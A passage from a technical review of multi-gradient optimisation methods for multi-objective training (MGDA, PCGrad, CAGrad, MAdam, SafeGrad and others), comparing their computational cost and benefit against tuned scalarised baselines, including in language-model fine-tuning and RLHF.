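They also prove that, if the interval grows in proportion to $K$, the number of backward passes needed to reach a given accuracy doesn't depend on $K$. For non-convex losses, the theorem requires $1 - \alpha$ to shrink towards zero, so the weights eventually freeze. Fixed weights converge at the same rate, so the theorem shows only that occasional reweighting doesn't harm convergence. The proof does show that reusing weights from an earlier batch avoids a source of bias. When a method computes its weights and its update from the same batch, the two are correlated. MGDA, for example, gives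 less weight to an objective whose gradient happens to be long in that batch, which biases the update.

### Sampling the objectives

A program can also compute gradients for only a few randomly chosen objectives at each step. Quinton and Rey propose this for very large $K$ and call it stochastic sub-Jacobian descent. In their experiments, each of 1,024 training images is a separate objective, and each step combines the gradients of 32.

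With a fixed-weight sum, sampling objectives adds noise but leaves the average update correct after rescaling. There is no reason to sample in that case, though, because scalarisation needs only one backward pass. MGDA's direction isn't a linear function of the gradients, so sampling also changes its average. Take three objectives with gradients $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 combine them to zero, so the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA should stop. The table shows what MGDA does if it uses only two of the gradients.

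| Objectives sampled | MGDA's direction | Inner product with the gradient left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.2, −0.6) | −1.2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.6, 0.2) | −1.2 |

Every draw harms the objective left out. The directions differ widely even though the gradients are exact, so sampling adds variance. A smaller learning rate would average out this variance, but the mean direction would still be $(0.2, 0.2)$ instead of zero. This bias makes objective 3 steadily worse.

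A running estimate of the Gram matrix avoids leaving objectives out. At each step, the program draws two objectives, computes their gradients, updates the three entries of the matrix that involve only those two, and solves with the whole matrix. One more backward pass gives the update, so a step takes three passes for any $K$. However, the entries are old, because each pair is drawn on average only once in 28 steps with eight objectives and once in 780 with forty.

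Entries computed at different times can also be inconsistent. Suppose the table holds an inner product of $-2$ from early in training, and both gradients have since shrunk to length 1. With equal weights, the computed squared length of the average gradient is $(1 + 1 - 4)/4 = -0.5$, but a squared length can't be negative. A solver would need a correction for such cases.

### MAdam

Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, use sampled pairs for a different purpose. (This is not the team behind FAMO.) Adam divides each coordinate of the merged gradient by a running average of its size. If a multi-objective method changes its weights, this average still reflects the old ones for many steps. MAdam keeps the objectives apart in the running averages and applies the current weights afterwards:

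$$F_{ij} \leftarrow \beta_2 F_{ij} + (1 - \beta_2)\, g_i \odot g_j , \qquad C = \sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j F_{ij} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so each $F_{ij}$ has as many entries as a gradient. The constant $\beta_2$ is Adam's own decay rate. MAdam divides the merged direction by $\sqrt{C}$ before passing it to Adam. It phases in this division early in training, while the averages are still unreliable.

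Updating every $F_{ij}$ would take $K$ gradients per step. MAdam instead draws two objectives at random, runs a backward pass for each, and updates only the averages that involve those two. Scalarisation with MAdam therefore takes three backward passes for any number of objectives. On shared data, that is 2.33 times the arithmetic of an ordinary step. MAdam uses the sampled gradients only to update the averages, so if CAGrad chooses the weights, it still needs all $K$ gradients in addition to MAdam's two passes.

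The memory grows with $K^2$, because MAdam stores $K(K+1)/2$ averages. For a model with seven billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the averages take 280 GB for four objectives and about 1,000 GB for eight. Ordinary training takes 112 GB for everything. With rank-16 adapters of 40 million parameters, the averages for eight objectives would take about 6 GB. Liu and colleagues name memory as the method's main limitation.

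They profiled MAdam on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the seven joint torques of a robot arm from 21 measurements, using one A6000 GPU.

| Method | Time per step (ms) | With MAdam | Peak memory (MiB) | With MAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 36.1 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 39.9 |
| CAGrad | 56.6 | 63.3 | 31.6 | 46.8 |

The network is tiny. The paper gives no parameter count, but if the 28 averages required for seven objectives account for the added memory, the shared layers have fewer than 200,000 parameters. At this size, fixed overheads take up most of the time. CAGrad takes only 1.6 times as long as equal weights, although the operation count for seven objectives on shared data gives a factor of 5. The added 7 milliseconds are therefore little help in estimating the added time for a language model.

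Liu and colleagues also measured how much training CAGrad needed to reach the same validation error with and without MAdam. With MAdam, it took 4,009 steps instead of 5,965, or 33% fewer. Each step used about 19% more operations, so the total fell by only 20%, from 14.1 to 11.3 trillion. With three seeds, the difference in steps is about 2.3 standard errors and the difference in operations about 1.2, so the reduction in computation could be due to chance.

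In an ablation with equal weights, the average error was 10.00 with sampled pairs and 10.33 with all pairs updated at every step (with a spread of 0.61 between seeds). The paper concludes that sampling is an unbiased estimator, but this holds only after the averages have settled. As the algorithm is written, they start at zero without the correction that Adam applies to its averages. If $\beta_2$ is 0.999, Adam's usual setting, then after 4,009 steps an average for a single objective ($F_{ii}$) has reached about 65% of its proper level, but one for a pair of different objectives has reached only about 15%, because MAdam updates it less often. Updating all pairs at every step would bring both to 98%. Sampling therefore weakens the cross terms that distinguish MAdam from a method that tracks each objective alone, and the effect grows with $K$.

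### The Gram matrix, one layer at a time

MAdam needs the products for every coordinate. The weights of MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL depend only on the Gram matrix, which is a sum over parameters and therefore a sum over layers. Quinton and Rey use this to avoid storing the Jacobian, their name for the table that has one objective's gradient in each row. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the forward pass and keep the activations.
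2. Start from all $K$ losses together and carry $K$ gradients with respect to the activations down through the network.
3. At each layer, form the $K$ gradients of that layer's parameters, add their inner products to the Gram matrix, and free them.
4. After the last layer, solve for the weights.
5. Run one more backward pass, from the weighted loss, to get the update.

In Llama-2-7B, the largest matrix inside a block has 45 million entries, so eight gradients for it take 0.7 GB, compared with 94 GB for seven extra gradients of the whole model. The gradients passed between layers take about another 1 GB for a batch of 16,000 tokens.

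The last step is additional arithmetic, because a program that had stored the gradients could add them up instead. On shared data, the total rises from $(2 + 4K)Pn$ to $(6 + 4K)Pn$ operations, so training on four objectives takes 3.67 times as much computation as an ordinary step instead of 3.00 times. On separate data, the total rises proportionally more, from $6Pn$ to $10Pn$, and the activations for all the objectives must be in memory at once.

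TorchJD, Quinton and Rey's library for PyTorch, implements this for any network structure and for most of the rules that return a weighted sum of gradients. One is their own rule, UPGrad, which replaces each gradient with the nearest direction that harms no objective and averages the results. For two objectives, UPGrad gives half of PCGrad's direction. For example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$ give $(0.05, 0.65)$. With three or more objectives, UPGrad, unlike PCGrad, still harms none of them to first order.

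Quinton and Rey compared the layer-by-layer version with one that stores the Jacobian, training small image networks with one objective per image. The layer-by-layer version was 42% to 89% faster and used 87% to 93% less memory. It should need more operations, so the speed-up probably comes from not writing 32 gradients to memory and reading them back. A language model with four objectives would gain less, because replacing four stored gradients with one saves 75% of their memory, compared with 97% for 32, and the parameters and optimiser state take up most of the total memory.

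When the objectives use separate data, most of the $K$ gradients with respect to an example's activations are zero, but TorchJD also still computes these zeros. Quinton and Rey describe avoiding them as an open challenge.

### Inner products from activations

For a linear layer, the inner products don't even require the gradients of the weights. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$, and let $\delta_{i,t}$ be the gradient of loss $i$ with respect to its output there. The gradient of the weight matrix is a sum over tokens, $\Gamma_i = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\, x_t^\top$. The inner product of two terms $\delta x^\top$ and $\delta' x'^\top$ is $(\delta^\top \delta')(x^\top x')$, so with shared data

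$$\langle \Gamma_i, \Gamma_j \rangle = \sum_t \sum_u \big(x_t^\top x_u\big)\big(\delta_{i,t}^\top\, \delta_{j,u}\big) .$$

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the inputs at two tokens are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Objective 1 has an output gradient of $1$ at the first token only, and objective 2 has an output gradient of $-1$ at the second only. The formula gives $1 \times (-1) = -1$. The weight gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and their inner product is also $-1$. The objectives conflict because their gradients have opposite signs on the first weight, even though their output gradients are nonzero at different tokens.

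The double sum is what makes this expensive. For $n$ tokens, a program first computes the $n$ by $n$ table of products $x_t^\top x_u$, then multiplies it by each objective's output gradients. If the layer has $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this takes about

$$2n^2\,(d_{\text{in}} + K d_{\text{out}})$$

operations, while forming the $K$ weight gradients takes $2Kn\, d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}$. The direct formula is cheaper only if

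$$n < \frac{K\, d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}} + K d_{\text{out}}} .$$

With four objectives and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is about 3,300 tokens, and adding objectives can raise it to 4,096 at most. The limit applies to all the tokens in the batch combined, so many short sequences take as much computation as one long sequence of the same total length.

Below the limit, the direct formula saves a useful amount of computation, because the first $K$ backward passes skip the weight gradients and take $2Pn$ operations each instead of $4Pn$. The table gives the operation count of a whole step relative to scalarisation, for four objectives on shared data and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096.

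| Tokens in the batch | Store all gradients | Layer by layer | Direct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 2.75 |
| 4,096 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| 32,768 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 15.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 43.0 |

The direct formula thus suits small batches of short texts. At the batch sizes used in most language-model training, forming each layer's gradients and then discarding them takes far less computation than the direct formula.

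### Random projection

Neither exact method combines easily with gradient accumulation, because the Gram matrix also includes inner products of gradients from different micro-batches. A random projection avoids this problem by compressing each gradient into a short list of numbers.

Let $S$ be a matrix with $\ell$ rows and one column per parameter, whose entries are random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $1/\ell$. The program keeps $Sg_i$, which has only $\ell$ entries. On average, $(Sg_i)^\top (Sg_j)$ equals $g_i^\top g_j$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two gradients, the standard error, as a fraction of the product of their lengths, is

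$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho^2}{\ell}} .$$

For nearly perpendicular gradients, the standard error of the estimated cosine is 0.1 when each gradient is reduced to 100 numbers, 0.016 with 4,096 (the size that OGC-DPO uses to select preference labels) and 0.001 with a million. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 4,096 numbers, a cosine of $-0.05$ is about three standard errors from zero, but a cosine of $-0.01$ is less than one, so its sign is unreliable.

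Projection errors matter most when gradients are nearly opposite. Suppose two gradients with billions of entries have the same lengths and angle as $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$. MGDA gives the second a weight of 0.235, and both objectives improve only if the weight is between 0.231 and 0.250. If each gradient is projected to 100 numbers, the resulting weight has a standard error of 0.006, and one of the objectives gets worse in more than a fifth of cases. With 4,096 numbers, the standard error falls to 0.0009, and this almost never happens.

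A program can't store $S$ for a large model, but it can regenerate its entries from a random seed. Projecting one gradient to $\ell$ numbers takes $2\ell P$ operations, a fraction $\ell/(2n)$ of the backward pass that produced it. For 4,096 numbers and 100,000 tokens, the fraction is 2%, not counting the time to generate the random entries. A version with less arithmetic randomly assigns each parameter a sign and one of $\ell$ totals, then adds the parameter's gradient entry to that total with that sign. This takes one addition per parameter and has about the same error.

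The projection of a sum of gradients is the sum of their projections, so gradients from different micro-batches and GPUs can be projected separately and then summed. Eight projected gradients of 4,096 numbers each take 131 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Their inner products still form the Gram matrix of actual vectors, so they can't be inconsistent with one another in the way that inner products computed at different times can be.

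The program still needs $K$ backward passes, and the objective weights aren't known until the last micro-batch. Running every micro-batch forward and backward again adds $6Pn$ operations, which for four objectives on shared data brings the step to 4.00 times the arithmetic of an ordinary one. Using the previous step's weights would avoid this second run. As each layer's gradient for objective $i$ arrives, the program computes its projection, adds the gradient times the old weight to a single buffer, and frees the gradient. Apart from the projections, four objectives then take 3.00 times the arithmetic of an ordinary step on shared data and no more than an ordinary step on separate data. Both cases need memory for one full gradient. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Quinton and Rey test this combination. PSMGD worked with weights up to seven steps old, which suggests that a delay of one step would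 do little harm, but this evidence comes only from small vision and molecule networks.

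## Whether the extra cost buys a better model

Papers that introduce a multi-gradient method usually report that it beats scalarisation. In 2022, two groups repeated such comparisons with carefully tuned baselines, and most of the advantage disappeared.

### Equal weights with better regularisation

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues tested the simplest form of scalarisation, which adds the losses with equal weights. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad, GradDrop, IMTL and random weighting on three image benchmarks and two sets of robot tasks, but no language benchmarks.

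The CelebA experiments used three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) for every method. They also added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and used validation data to pick the final model. The robot experiments stabilised training with a larger store of past experience, regularisation and a different way of normalising rewards. No multi-gradient method consistently did better than equal weights.

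On CelebA, an epoch with PCGrad took about 35 times as long as one with equal weights, within the range of 27 to 40 that the operation count gives for 40 objectives. On fifty robot tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop each took more than a week, enough time for eleven runs with equal weights.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that multi-gradient methods work partly as regularisers. Without any regularisation on CelebA, a model trained with equal weights overfitted sooner than models trained with multi-gradient methods, and adding weight decay delayed the overfitting in much the same way. MGDA can also stop at a Pareto stationary point where the total loss could still fall, which resembles ending training early. If this explanation is right, the methods should help most when a model makes many passes over a small dataset.

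### Translation with tuned weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, did include language. They trained models to translate from English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the main model small, at 120 million parameters, so that the two languages would compete for capacity.

They set the weights by sampling. If 30% of the examples come from one language, its loss has an average weight of 0.3. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. They tried MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, GradNorm and random weighting with the same six learning rates, and all runs for a given pair had the same batch size and number of steps.

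For French with Chinese or German, every method gave results on the same trade-off curve as scalarisation. The methods' weights barely changed during most runs, so they behaved much like fixed weights. There was little overfitting with French and Chinese, so regularisation can't fully explain why the methods had no advantage over scalarisation.

Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. For this pair, a 30/70 split gave the best test results on both languages. The multi-gradient methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse on the test data.

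Xin and colleagues also simulated tuning with only three learning rates, and found that the result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three as it did between random seeds. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore produce an apparent gain that is large compared with the variation between seeds. On CelebA, published error rates range from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA and from 8.71% to 9.99% for scalarisation. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, MGDA reached 9.53% and scalarisation 9.23%.

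Scalarisation ran at 11.52 steps per second and MGDA at 4.81, so MGDA took 2.4 times as long. Scalarisation could train a model with four times as many layers in slightly less time than MGDA needed, and this larger model gave a better trade-off curve everywhere. However, a larger model takes more computation to use once trained.

The 2.4-fold slowdown probably doesn't apply to large models. Because the two languages have separate data, most of it must come from the implementation or from overheads that take up a large share of a small network's training time. The slowdown was much smaller in multilingual fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model, and the extra time would not be enough to train a model four times as deep.

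### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

These experiments don't show that fixed weights can reach every good trade-off. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studied the question in a linear network with a shared layer and a separate output for each objective. The objectives compete when the shared layer has fewer features than there are objectives. With at least as many features, all $K$ objectives can reach their own best loss together, and any positive weights lead there.

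Hu and colleagues analyse networks with one shared feature and networks with $K-1$ shared features, where $K$ is the number of objectives. Under some technical assumptions, fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front only if a certain condition holds. With one feature, the condition is that the signs of some objectives' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Two objectives always meet it, because flipping the sign of one removes any negative correlation. In this model, fixed weights can therefore miss part of the front only when there are at least three objectives, and the condition rapidly becomes less likely to hold as more are added.

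For example, three objectives might share one feature, with ideal predictions of length 1 and an inner product of $-0.2$ between each pair. Each objective's score is the squared inner product of its ideal prediction with the feature, which is also scaled to length 1, so a perfect score is 1. The best balanced solution scores 0.36 on all three objectives, and no other solution improves one score without lowering another. The network can also score 0.8 on any one objective and 0.2 on the other two.

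Now choose any fixed weights that sum to 1. The largest of them, $\lambda$, is at least one third. Favouring that objective gives a weighted total of

$$0.8\lambda + 0.2(1 - \lambda) = 0.2 + 0.6\lambda \ge 0.4 ,$$

while the balanced solution gives 0.36. No choice of weights therefore makes the balanced solution the best one.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a robot arm. They trained 100,000 one-feature models to predict three joint torques, using random fixed weights on the three losses. Most of these models predicted only one or two of the torques well, while MGDA and MGDA-UB found balanced solutions that none of the fixed weights reached. Hu and colleagues don't present this as a refutation of Xin and colleagues, since the settings are so different.

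One proposed remedy is to pick between two trained networks at random for each input. The average losses then lie on the straight line between the two networks' losses, which provides trade-offs that fixed weights can't reach.

A language model in RLHF samples its responses, so it can do something similar on its own. If a policy could represent every distribution over responses, mixing two policies would give the average of their expected rewards, and every Pareto optimal set of expected rewards would maximise some weighted sum of the rewards. Real models only approximate that range of distributions. Many policies could also tie for the same weighted sum, and a user may prefer one balanced response to a mixture of extreme ones. Still, the linear result is weak evidence that scalarisation misses important trade-offs in RLHF.

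### Losses on different scales

Equal weights are a poor choice when one loss is much larger than another. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs there gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were sufficient on the same dataset, but they allowed each measure to come from a different point in training, so their result doesn't show that a single model did well at both tasks.

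Some multi-gradient methods, such as Nash-MTL, automatically correct for differences in loss scale, but so do several of the loss-based rules. A multi-gradient method that beats equal weights on badly scaled losses may therefore do so only because it corrects the scale.

The size of a task's gradient doesn't reliably indicate how much a model gains from training on that task. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which tasks with larger gradients supplied more of the training examples. The more strongly the sampling favoured these tasks, the lower the models' average performance was. This is a reason to correct gradient imbalances in language models, but it doesn't show that the correction has to be recomputed at every step.

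In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) instead use gradient measurements to choose fixed weights without a compute-intensive search. They found that weights that work well tend to make the objectives' gradients similar in size. With four objectives on shared data, computing separate gradients throughout a run would add 200% to its computation, while doing so for only the first 5% of the run would add 10%.

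### How many scalarised runs the same computation buys

Searching for weights also takes a lot of compute, and Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive. If the weights change in steps of 0.1, there are nine ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 36 for three and 84 for four. Trying each of those 84 with six learning rates would take 504 runs.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same total computation. Suppose a multi-gradient run takes $R$ times as much computation as a scalarised run, and the multi-gradient method has its own hyperparameter with $H$ values to try. Trying them all takes as much computation as $RH$ scalarised runs. If both methods also need a search over learning rates, the search multiplies both totals by the same factor. The table uses the step-time ratios from the earlier sections.

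| Training | $R$ | $H$ | Full scalarised runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF, three objectives, very long responses | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF, three objectives, moderate responses | 1.40 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, five values to try | 1.40 | 5 | 7 |
| Supervised, three objectives on shared data | 2.33 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, five values to try | 2.33 | 5 | 11 |
| Supervised, eight objectives on shared data | 5.67 | 1 | 5 |

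With three objectives on shared data, a multi-gradient run must therefore beat the better of two scalarised runs with different weights. If scores across different weights followed a bell curve, the better of two runs would score an average of 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five would score 1.16 above it. Comparing the method with a single scalarised run favours it by that margin.

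Tuning a method's hyperparameter can take more compute than the extra backward passes. CAGrad's constant $c$ may need to be tuned for each new application, and trying five values raises the compute from the equivalent of two scalarised runs to eleven. MGDA and PCGrad have no such constant.

The budget argument is weakest in RLHF with long responses, where separate gradients add little computation to each run but every further set of fixed weights requires new rollouts. A method that finds a good balance in one run could save a lot of computation, but the user has little control over which balance it finds. In the translation experiments, MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the final score and below it when the two languages counted equally.

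Some newer papers still use weak baselines. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) lists a success rate of 0.49 for scalarisation on ten robot tasks, the same figure that *FAMO* gave in 2023. Kurin and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that, with more stable training, scalarisation matches the multi-gradient methods on these tasks.

### SafeGrad: keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

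Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes a safe language model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. One objective is the customer's task, and the other is to stay safe on a small set of trusted examples. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the customer's task and $g_s$ the gradient of the safety loss. When they conflict, SafeGrad uses

$$d = g_u - \frac{g_u^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s + \rho\, g_s ,$$

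where $\rho$ sets the weight on safety. PCGrad would project both gradients, but SafeGrad projects only the customer's. A small plain gradient step therefore always improves the safety loss, possibly at the customer's expense. With $g_s = (1, 0)$, $g_u = (-3, 1)$ and $\rho = 1$, the direction is $(1, 1)$. Its inner product is 1 with the safety gradient and $-2$ with the customer's, so the customer's task gets worse.

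The safety loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The main experiment fine-tunes Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 customer examples, of which 5% to 25% are harmful. SafeInstr, the simple baseline, mixes 100 safety examples into the customer's data. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

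| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 94.2 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad has a large advantage over mixing when much of the data is harmful, and it loses only half a point of accuracy. But besides the projection, SafeGrad uses a different safety loss from SafeInstr, and at every step it adds a batch of safety examples with the same weight as the customer's batch. In SafeInstr, only one example in eleven concerns safety.

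With 20% harmful data, SafeInstr's harmful score was 32.7. SafeGrad's was 11.7 with an ordinary supervised safety loss and 4.4 with the KL loss. The KL loss accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the projection and the greater weight on safety together account for the rest. Yi and colleagues don't report a run with the same losses and weights but no projection, so the projection's separate benefit is unknown.

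The projection's effect could be small. Collecting the terms in $g_s$ shows that it only increases the weight on safety, from $\rho$ to $\rho + |g_u^\top g_s| / \|g_s\|^2$. At 25% harmful data, the cosine between the gradients was $-0.05$. If the two gradients were equally long, the projection would raise the weight from 1 to 1.05. The increase would be larger if the safety gradient were much shorter, which is likely early in training because the KL loss starts at its minimum.

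Yi and colleagues measure GPU use as memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning took 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with the supervised loss 14.4, and SafeGrad with the KL loss 27.7. They give no figure for SafeInstr, but it trains on 10% more examples than ordinary fine-tuning, so it should take about 8 gigabyte-hours.

Little of this increase comes from keeping the gradients separate, since the objectives have separate data and only the LoRA adapters are trained. If the safety batch is as large as the customer's, SafeGrad processes twice as many examples per step, which accounts for the doubling. The KL loss also needs the original model's predictions. Yi and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to a separate reference model, but with LoRA, switching off the adapters recovers the original model. A scalarised run with the same batches and loss would take nearly the same computation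 as SafeGrad, so the missing control could fairly compare one run of each.

### Reinforcement learning across several domains

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests PCGrad in reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models train on mathematics and chat, and a second experiment adds instruction following. Modular gradient surgery applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention part of one layer.

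Each domain has its own prompts, so the main extra work is the projections. Cai and colleagues say these took about 163 seconds of a roughly 30-hour run, or 0.15%. All the methods in the table used two epochs of training, and the scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Training | Llama, two domains | Qwen, two domains | Llama, three domains | Qwen, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
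| PCGrad on the whole model | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 43.0 |
| Modular gradient surgery | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 45.0 |

The gains for Llama are substantial in both experiments. For Qwen, modular surgery gains 4.5 points with two domains but only 0.4 with three. About 3 of the 4.5 points come from a single chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. With equal mixing and no surgery, adding the third domain raised the chat average from 38.0 to 49.3, so the two-domain baseline may have been a poor run. Cai and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs.

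They trained Qwen on mixtures with 10% and 90% mathematics, and even the model trained on the 90% mixture did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. But their main comparison uses only the equal mixture. It includes a method that normalises advantages within each domain and doesn't need separate gradients. That method scored 41.9 on Qwen with two domains, and its gain was a third of the gain from surgery.

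### Matched computation and tuned baselines

The table lists how several language-model comparisons handle computation and the scalarised baseline.

| Comparison | Computation | Scalarised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, translation | Same steps, but MGDA took 2.4 times as long | Nine weightings and six learning rates |
| GAPO | No step times | Weights set by preference |
| MGDA-Decoupled | One epoch on the same data | Equal weights |
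| Ortho-LoRA | Same epochs, 1.4 times as long | Summed losses |
| Bucket-Level MOO | Same epochs, somewhat longer | Equal weights on balanced data |
| Yi and colleagues, SafeGrad | Up to 3.8 times the memory-time of ordinary fine-tuning | Simple mixing |
| Cai and colleagues, modular surgery | Same epochs, nearly the same time | Equal mixing |

Only Xin and colleagues searched the weights thoroughly, and they didn't match the total computation either. Their 54 scalarised runs took almost four times as long as MGDA's six. Their result shows that fixed weights could reach the same trade-offs, but it doesn't show that a search using the same amount of computation would have found them. The MAdam paper compares the computation needed to reach equal quality, but on robot-arm data and without a tuned scalarised baseline.

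Modular surgery, MGDA-Decoupled and Bucket-Level MOO take little or no extra time, so their comparisons come closer to matching computation. Equal weights are a reasonable baseline for someone who can do only one run and has no idea which weights to use. Against that baseline, the gains are clear for Llama in reinforcement learning and for multilingual translation, but small for MGDA-Decoupled. None of the three comparisons tests whether better fixed weights would have produced the same gains.
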